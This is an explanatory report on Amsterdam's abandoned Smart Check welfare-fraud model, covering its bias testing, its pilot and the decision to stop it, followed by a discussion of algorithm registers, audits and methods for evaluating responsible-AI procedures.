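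Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The city's investigators could demand bank records or visit applicants at home, and payments might be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

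The developers followed most of the advice in this field. They chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to trace, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

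The Participation Council did not. This was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and two more meetings failed to persuade its members. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections:

- Variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model.
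- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, and carried on.

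### What the tests found

In 2022 Amsterdam ran the first model on recent welfare applications, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results and those of the later pilot.

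| Who chose the applications | Groups with more wrong flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | People without Dutch citizenship (30% more likely), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) and men (14% more likely) |
| Reweighted model, on the same test applications | Men; the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared |
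| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more likely than men), Dutch nationals and people with children |

Reweighting means giving some training cases more influence than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, the developers gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. In internal tests, the new model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

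The size of the gap depended on how the city measured it. These are the first model's results.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flags (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
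| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The third is equivalent to the grant agency's wrong-flag rate, and it makes the gap look more than twice as large (70% instead of 29%). By the last measure, Dutch applicants were the disadvantaged group. When groups differ in how many applications deserve investigation, improving one of these ratios tends to make another worse. Reweighting worsened the measure based on the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested.

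### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the 2023 live pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. (The city dates the start to April, Lighthouse to June.) According to Lighthouse, the number of investigations mostly rose, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. One likely cause was that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

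The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of performance is easier to check because Lighthouse published its code and the city's aggregate results. But the city's description of the bias analysis is fair. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the measured ratio of women's to men's wrongful-flag rates was 1.22, its 95% interval would run from about 0.92 to 1.61, so chance could explain the gap. With four times as many applicants, the interval would be about 1.06 to 1.40.

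The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was statistically reasonable. But the tests now affected people who needed money, and the team could not rule out that the model was discriminating against them. In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that automated unequal treatment was an inevitable risk and that the city hadn't shown the model to be useful enough to justify it.

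Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The official reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. Groot Wassink also told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised a decision to continue. The following April, the council endorsed the decision to stop.

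The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and warned that this was only an estimate. That is roughly €330 per application in the pilot.

### Two readings of the same case

The process arguably worked. The city tested its model before use, corrected a serious bias, piloted the corrected version and abandoned it when it failed. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Half a million euros is also small compared with the cost of a scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

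On the other reading, the process failed 20 months before the pilot ended, when the city overrode the Participation Council. The council had objected to the project's purpose, and the developers responded mainly by changing its variables. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, later asked whether the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

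There were also alternatives that the city could have considered in 2022. Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study of how Dutch cities comply with privacy law, found a striking figure in the city's own documents: applicants filled in 95% of applications unclearly or incompletely. Bagchi asks why the city did not fix that problem first, since it might then have needed no model. (Bits of Freedom, the campaign group that published the study, is one that de Zwart used to run.)

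De Koning doubted that the full Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, and thought its members were too emotional about the benefit system. Research suggests more safeguards would indeed have made little difference. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition. But this is a reason to settle the objection before spending the money, since the city could not expect to overcome it by changing the design.

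The two readings are about different gates. The pilot gate worked, because the city collected evidence about the model and acted on it. But the city had no effective problem gate, where someone with authority would have had to accept or reject the council's argument. The pilot's failure did not prove that argument right, because whether it was proportionate to process everyone's data to find fraud in 3% of applications did not depend on how accurate or even-handed the model was.

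Nobody can yet say whether applicants are better off. The model no longer assesses them, but the city went back to using caseworkers, who it had found were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this difficult and called it "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in its human decisions but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

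### What public records reveal

Anyone can look up Smart Check in the Dutch government's national Algorithm Register. Its entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide, and gives the model's status as "out of use". The city last changed the entry in September 2025, and still claims there that the model treats almost all groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing which applications to investigate. The entry doesn't mention the pilot's results or the reason for stopping. An auditor relying on it would find good evidence that the city followed a procedure, but would probably get the other two questions wrong.

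The register is also a poor basis for counting how many organisations comply. It contained 1,074 algorithms in September 2025, but registration is voluntary. Bagchi compared it with other evidence on the ten largest cities:

- Breda had registered nothing, although journalists had found it searching data for fraud in poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis.
- Rotterdam had registered 18 algorithms, while its audit office had identified at least 60 advanced ones that might be risky.
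- Tilburg had registered 13 and had no impact assessment for any of them.

Amsterdam registered 66, far more than the others, but its entries have gaps too. In the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* list, the impact assessment field is blank for a retired system that helped find illegal holiday rentals, even though the city classed the system as "impactful".

Bagchi also asked the ten cities for their impact assessments of fraud-detection and risk-profiling systems. Only four sent documents in time for the study, and these covered 11 systems. Three were too late, two said they used no such systems, and Tilburg had no assessments to send. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these numbers because nobody knows how many systems should have had an assessment. Where assessments existed, it was often unclear what the city's data protection officer had advised.

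Auditors learn more when they examine systems directly. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) introduces one such audit. The court first had to develop basic requirements because the government had none. The full report, published under the court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, found that three of the nine algorithms met them. The court selected the nine through a risk analysis, so the result doesn't describe government algorithms in general.

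A city can also have good rules that its staff don't follow. Utrecht developed its own ethical assessment, which covers questions such as whether an algorithm changes the balance of power between the city and its residents. But Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025) reports that staff don't always follow the city's rules on algorithms, so it is unclear whether they do enough to reduce the risks.

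### Whether the tools have an effect

Researchers have written a lot about responsible-AI tools, such as checklists, impact assessments and software for testing bias, but have seldom measured what the tools achieve. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that evaluations tend to focus on usability, such as how individual users interact with a tool and whether they find it easy to use. Several of the publications it reviewed left effectiveness "in practice" to future work.

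The two qualities can conflict. One evaluation in the scoping study compared an automated tool with an interactive one. The automated tool saved users time, but they might understand less because they explored less. It would do better in a usability test even if the interactive tool would have led developers to notice a problem.

The wider evidence on industry practice also doesn't measure how a procedure affects the public. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems and found that practitioners still have limited training, uneven support from their organisations and few methods that suit their daily work. These findings help explain why a procedure might change nothing. The Stanford and ICLR studies looked for changes in projects, but they didn't measure effects on the public either.

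Two methods from January 2026 try to collect better evidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the idea of assurance from accounting. An audit, in their terms, mostly examines a system's results after release and looks for failures. Assurance examines both the results and the process that produced them, throughout the system's life, and aims to improve them. Their prototype has four parts:

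1. A chart of who is responsible for what at each stage.
2. Interview questions for each role, from senior managers to the people affected.
3. A "maturity matrix", which compares the process and its results with good practice.
4. A template for a report with recommendations.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. But they ran the trials themselves, and a method can find problems without getting anyone to fix them. They also don't try to prove that a better process causes better outcomes, which would take long studies across many fields.

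The other method, Impact-AI, is for projects that claim to benefit society or the environment, although auditors can use it on others. Züger, State and Winter developed it with nongovernmental organisations and describe it in *Impact Matters!* (2026). Once a system is in use, outside auditors interview the project's staff and other people involved. They ask how the project makes decisions, what data and model it uses, and what social, environmental and economic effects it has. They also ask for its theory of change, an account of how its work is supposed to produce the intended benefit. The auditors then rate the answers against published criteria, but they don't give a label or check legal compliance.

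One of the method's criteria is a public argument that AI serves the public interest better than the alternatives. Amsterdam would have had to explain why it needed a model more than a clearer application form. The method's weakness is that it relies on interviews, and staff may sincerely believe in benefits that nobody has measured. The grant agency should therefore also give its auditors figures on delays, appeals and refusals for each group.

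### When paperwork replaces judgement

Critics argue that a documented procedure can do harm by making a bad project look respectable. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) warn that companies' efforts can become a "misleading veneer of trustworthy processes". They cite 2022 figures showing that 76% of large companies signalled a commitment to AI ethics through promises, staff or public statements, but only 9% documented their data and models, and 2% kept a log of incidents.

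Amsterdam is a harder case because the city made a real effort. De Zwart said the city had "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and still continued with a fundamentally bad idea. IJmker worried that the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, which she called "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

When a procedure divides approval among several people, they can all sign off without anyone deciding whether the project should exist. For example, a privacy officer may approve the use of data, a consultant the method and a data scientist the bias test, while each assumes that someone else has approved the purpose. If the project later harms people, each of them can truthfully say that they did their part.

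Dutch audit offices found something similar. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive's reply to an audit, notes that the city's framework for algorithms adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. The auditors still urged the executive to make decisions about fairness itself, rather than leave them to others. The executive agreed and promised that high-risk algorithms would in future need its approval. The reply came six weeks before Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check, though the timing alone doesn't prove a connection. In Rotterdam, the audit office's main criticism was likewise that the city left civil servants to deal with ethical risks that called for political decisions, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2*.

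The best reply to the critics is that records let other people challenge a decision later. Bagchi, who is critical of the cities, argues that without written assessments, neither an auditor nor a privacy officer can easily evaluate a system. Many municipal staff are on temporary contracts and take what they know with them when they leave.

Smart Check supports this reply. When Lighthouse requested the model and its documents in 2023, the city handed them over immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' data, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first that Lighthouse knows of. The public learned from these tests that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the journalists had to trust the city's totals,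 and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Records are a protection only when they include the results and someone outside the organisation can get them. The decision to build a system at all also needs an entry like those the grant agency wrote for each of its applicants' suggestions, so that the executive on the project board cannot later blame the bias test. At the problem gate, the entry could read, "The executive on the project board considered the objection that no applicant should receive a fraud score, and rejected it for these reasons."

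### Checks for a completed review

An organisation with several completed reviews can count the following. Each count can mislead if someone reads it alone.

| Check | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Designs changed | The share of reviews that altered the purpose, data, model or safeguards, judged against the plan from before the review | Reviewers can ask for trivial changes to raise the share |
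| Projects stopped | The share that gatekeepers ended, and separately the share that teams withdrew during review | A low share may mean that teams drop bad ideas before they reach a gate |
| Objections answered | Objections with a published reason, and separately those that changed a decision | A polite refusal counts as an answer |
| Conditions met | The share of conditions that someone outside the team confirmed by the due date | Easy conditions raise the share |
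| Effect on people | Delays, refusals, appeals and serious harm for each group, against the old procedure | Other changes may explain the difference |

None of these should become a target. A panel that had to stop one project in ten might stop a good one to meet its quota. A small number of reviews can also mislead. If each project had a 10% chance of refusal, a panel would still refuse none in 20 reviews about one time in eight.

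The count of objections needs the closest reading. In Amsterdam, an auditor could record that the city acted on two of the Participation Council's three objections, those about variables and personal data. This would look like a good result even though the council had asked the city in its letter to stop. An auditor should follow at least one objection to a project's purpose through the file to see who considered it, when, and whether that person had the power to accept it.
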